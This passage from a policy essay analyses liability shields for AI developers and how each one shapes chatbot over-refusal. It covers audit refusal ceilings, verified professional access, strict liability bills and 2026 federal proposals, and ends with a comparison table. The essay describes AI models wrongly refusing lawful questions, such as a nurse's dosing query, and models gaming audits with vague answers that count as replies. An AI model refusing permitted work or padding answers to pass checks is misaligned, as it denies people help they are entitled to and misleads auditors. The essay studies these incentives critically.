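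A developer might also try to influence which questions count as borderline. If half of the 10,000 questions were so easy that no model refused them, a model could refuse 4% of the hard ones and still meet the 2% ceiling. A set of real requests from hospitals, laboratories and security teams would be harder to pad with easy questions. The auditor would also have to test the finished product with its filters on, since Fable 5 looked far more permissive without them.

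Giving vague answers is perhaps the easiest way to cheat. A model could reply to the nurse with three paragraphs on opioid safety and no dose, and grading software might count this as an answer. Pharmacists would notice, but grading 10,000 answers at five minutes each would take them more than 800 hours. A random sample of 500 would take about 42 hours and should be enough to catch a developer that often weakens its answers.

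Auditors also have an interest in pleasing the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a body to oversee the auditors. The coauthors include both Ball and Weil, who disagree about liability shields, though not every coauthor endorses every claim. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that audits cannot yet rule out serious deception by the developer. If auditors bought access through ordinary accounts, developers would at least find it harder to show them a special version of the model.

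### Appeals and verified access

An appeal to an outside body would come too late for the nurse. A faster appeal could let the nurse explain the question's purpose and have a second, more careful model reconsider it within seconds. Staff could later review some of these decisions and correct the filter. Van Hoboken and Keller recommend that platforms tell users what they removed and why, and give them a chance to respond. A developer would have to give vaguer reasons, since a detailed explanation would show the poisoner how to word the next attempt.

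Appeals are a poor measure of how often a model wrongly refuses, because most refused users won't appeal. The shield could instead require the developer to have experts review a random sample of real refusals. This would estimate what share of refusals in everyday use are wrong, which the auditor's test can't do. But the experts would read some very private conversations, so the developer would need to remove names and probably ask for consent.

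Verified access gives the developer information that the question doesn't contain. Suppose 100,000 people ask about lethal doses for lawful reasons and 100 others ask because they want to hurt somebody. A filter refuses 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. Now suppose 60,000 of the lawful users and three of the dangerous ones can prove that they work in health care. If the model always answers verified users, wrongful refusals fall from 20,000 to 8,000, and about two more dangerous people get an answer.

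Anthropic already gives vetted users of Mythos looser filters. Legislators could build on this by shielding a developer from claims over answers to verified professionals, if the developer had properly checked their credentials. Refusing to answer a verified nurse would then barely reduce the developer's legal risk. The nurse and the hospital would still be responsible for how they used the answer, much as under the RISE Act.

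The other 40,000 lawful users might be worse off. They include students, novelists and people caring for a dying parent at home, who have no hospital badge. A developer might feel freer to refuse them once professionals had their own service, so the auditor would need to apply the refusal ceiling to the public product separately.

### Ordinary negligence and strict liability

Having no shield would leave developers under ordinary negligence law, where over-refusal already happens, as ChatGPT's blocked names illustrate.

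The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model bill for state legislatures that would go further than negligence by imposing strict liability. A developer would pay for catastrophic harm caused by its AI model however careful it had been. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

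Strict liability removes one cause of excessive caution. Under it, the chance of being held liable, F(x) in Calfee and Craswell's formula, is always 1, so extra precautions can't improve a developer's odds in court. They save the developer exactly the cost of the harm they prevent. But the developer still doesn't receive the benefits that lawful users get from an answer. Suppose raising the refusal rate by one percentage point prevents $5 million of harm. If refusing doesn't affect the odds in court, a developer with a 40% chance of losing under negligence saves $2 million, while one under strict liability saves $5 million.

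The bill limits this pressure to catastrophes, so it should mainly affect questions about weapons and cyberattacks. However, the thresholds apply to harm from a single event or over any 12-month period. If a court added together separate poisonings linked to one popular model, the pressure could extend to questions about drug doses.

Developers that release a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm. They can't make released copies refuse more requests later, so some might stop releasing weights, much as Craigslist closed a whole section of its site.

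The Institute for Law and AI argues for strict liability on the economic ground that companies take too much risk when other people bear the losses. Strict liability would also spare victims from having to prove what went wrong inside a laboratory they can't inspect. Nobody would have to check whether the developer had been diligent, although a court would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm. But a company with only $20 billion to lose would treat a $125 billion disaster as if it cost 84% less. Van Hoboken and Keller write that lawyers have generally considered strict liability for users' posts incompatible with free expression. The same objection applies to chatbots if strict liability leads developers to make them refuse lawful questions.

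### The federal drafts of autumn 2026

Recent federal proposals would mostly add to developers' liability or duties rather than shield them. In September, Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could block the release of certain models, subject to a challenge in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof of reasonable steps.

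A developer that needed approval to release a model would lose far more from a failed safety test than from refusing biology students. The pressure to over-refuse could be greater than under a liability shield, because a blocked model earns nothing. But the senators had not published a text, and their talks had stalled by the end of September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that a committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

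Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a narrower bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Experience with FOSTA suggests that the threat of prison can make companies withdraw lawful services, so the bill might lead AI models to refuse cyber-defense students even more often.

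On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). It focuses on what AI agents do, so it may not cover a chatbot that only answers questions. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, is closer to the European approach. It would require developers to publish and follow safety plans and submit to audits, or face civil penalties and injunctions (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026).

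These proposals had not become law by early November. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that Trahan planned to pursue both independent testing and clearer liability when Democrats take control in January, but that any such bill was unlikely to become law under President Trump. The administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that legal experts were unsure how far that law applies when a developer and a user have both shaped what a model did.

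### Refused users and unpaid victims

Supporters of a shield can reply that rejecting it may leave nurses worse off, because developers have more reason to refuse under ordinary liability than under a shield that refusing doesn't help them keep. Strict liability could increase that difference. A critic who cares mainly about over-refusal should therefore object to badly written conditions, not to every shield.

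If a developer is shielded from liability, somebody else has to bear the cost of the harm. If someone poisons and kills a relative, the family can sue the poisoner, who may be in prison with no money. The Institute for Law and AI told senators that existing law already does too little to deter criminal misuse of AI and may leave victims uncompensated. A shield would remove the one defendant able to pay, even when the developer had been careless in a way its certificate didn't cover.

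Legislators could compensate victims without making each answer a legal risk. In the 1980s Congress sharply limited lawsuits against vaccine makers and created a program, funded by a tax on each dose, that compensates people with certain injuries. A similar tax on AI subscriptions wouldn't rise when a model answered one more nurse's question, so it would create no pressure to refuse. But it would give developers no reason to be careful unless the rate depended on their safety record. The rate could also depend on how often their models wrongly refuse. Families would still have to show that a chatbot contributed to a death, which is much harder than showing that a patient received a vaccine.

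The table compares the designs. Most entries on refusals are predictions, because few of these rules have ever applied to an AI developer.

| Design | Pressure to refuse | Effect on safety | Who can check compliance | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for published documents | Low | Weak unless outsiders use the documents | A judge, quickly | RISE Act and SB 3444, neither enacted |
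| Immunity lost if harm occurs | High | Strong incentive, but also rewards luck | Anyone, after the harm | Fiala and Husovec's hosts |
| Rebuttable presumption | Near ordinary liability if weak, lower if strong | Keeps some threat of lawsuits | A court, after the harm | SB 813 as amended and Ohio's bill, neither tested |
| Sliding loss of protection | Lower near the pass mark | Small failures cost little | An auditor, then a court | Calfee and Craswell's theory |
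| Shield for disasters only | Little change for everyday questions | Weakens the incentive to prevent disasters | A court | SB 3444, never enacted |
| Shield for smaller harms only | Lower for everyday questions | Keeps liability for disasters | A court, after an early damage estimate | Ball's proposal, untested |
| Immunity with separate fines | Depends on which errors regulators punish | Depends on the regulator | Regulators and auditors | Digital Services Act and NetzDG |
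| Two-sided standard | Limited by the refusal ceiling | Strong if the questions stay hidden | An independent auditor | Article 17 and Fiala and Husovec, both indirect |
| Verified access | Low for professionals, perhaps higher for others | Small added risk from dishonest professionals | Employers and auditors | Anthropic's vetted access to Mythos |
| Ordinary negligence | Moderate and hard to predict | Moderate | A court, after the harm | ChatGPT's blocked names |
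| Strict liability for catastrophes | High for questions about weapons | Strong up to what the developer can pay | No check on diligence, but a court must decide causation | Economic theory |
| Federal duty of care | Possibly high before a release | Depends on the final text | The Commerce Department and courts | None, since the talks stalled |
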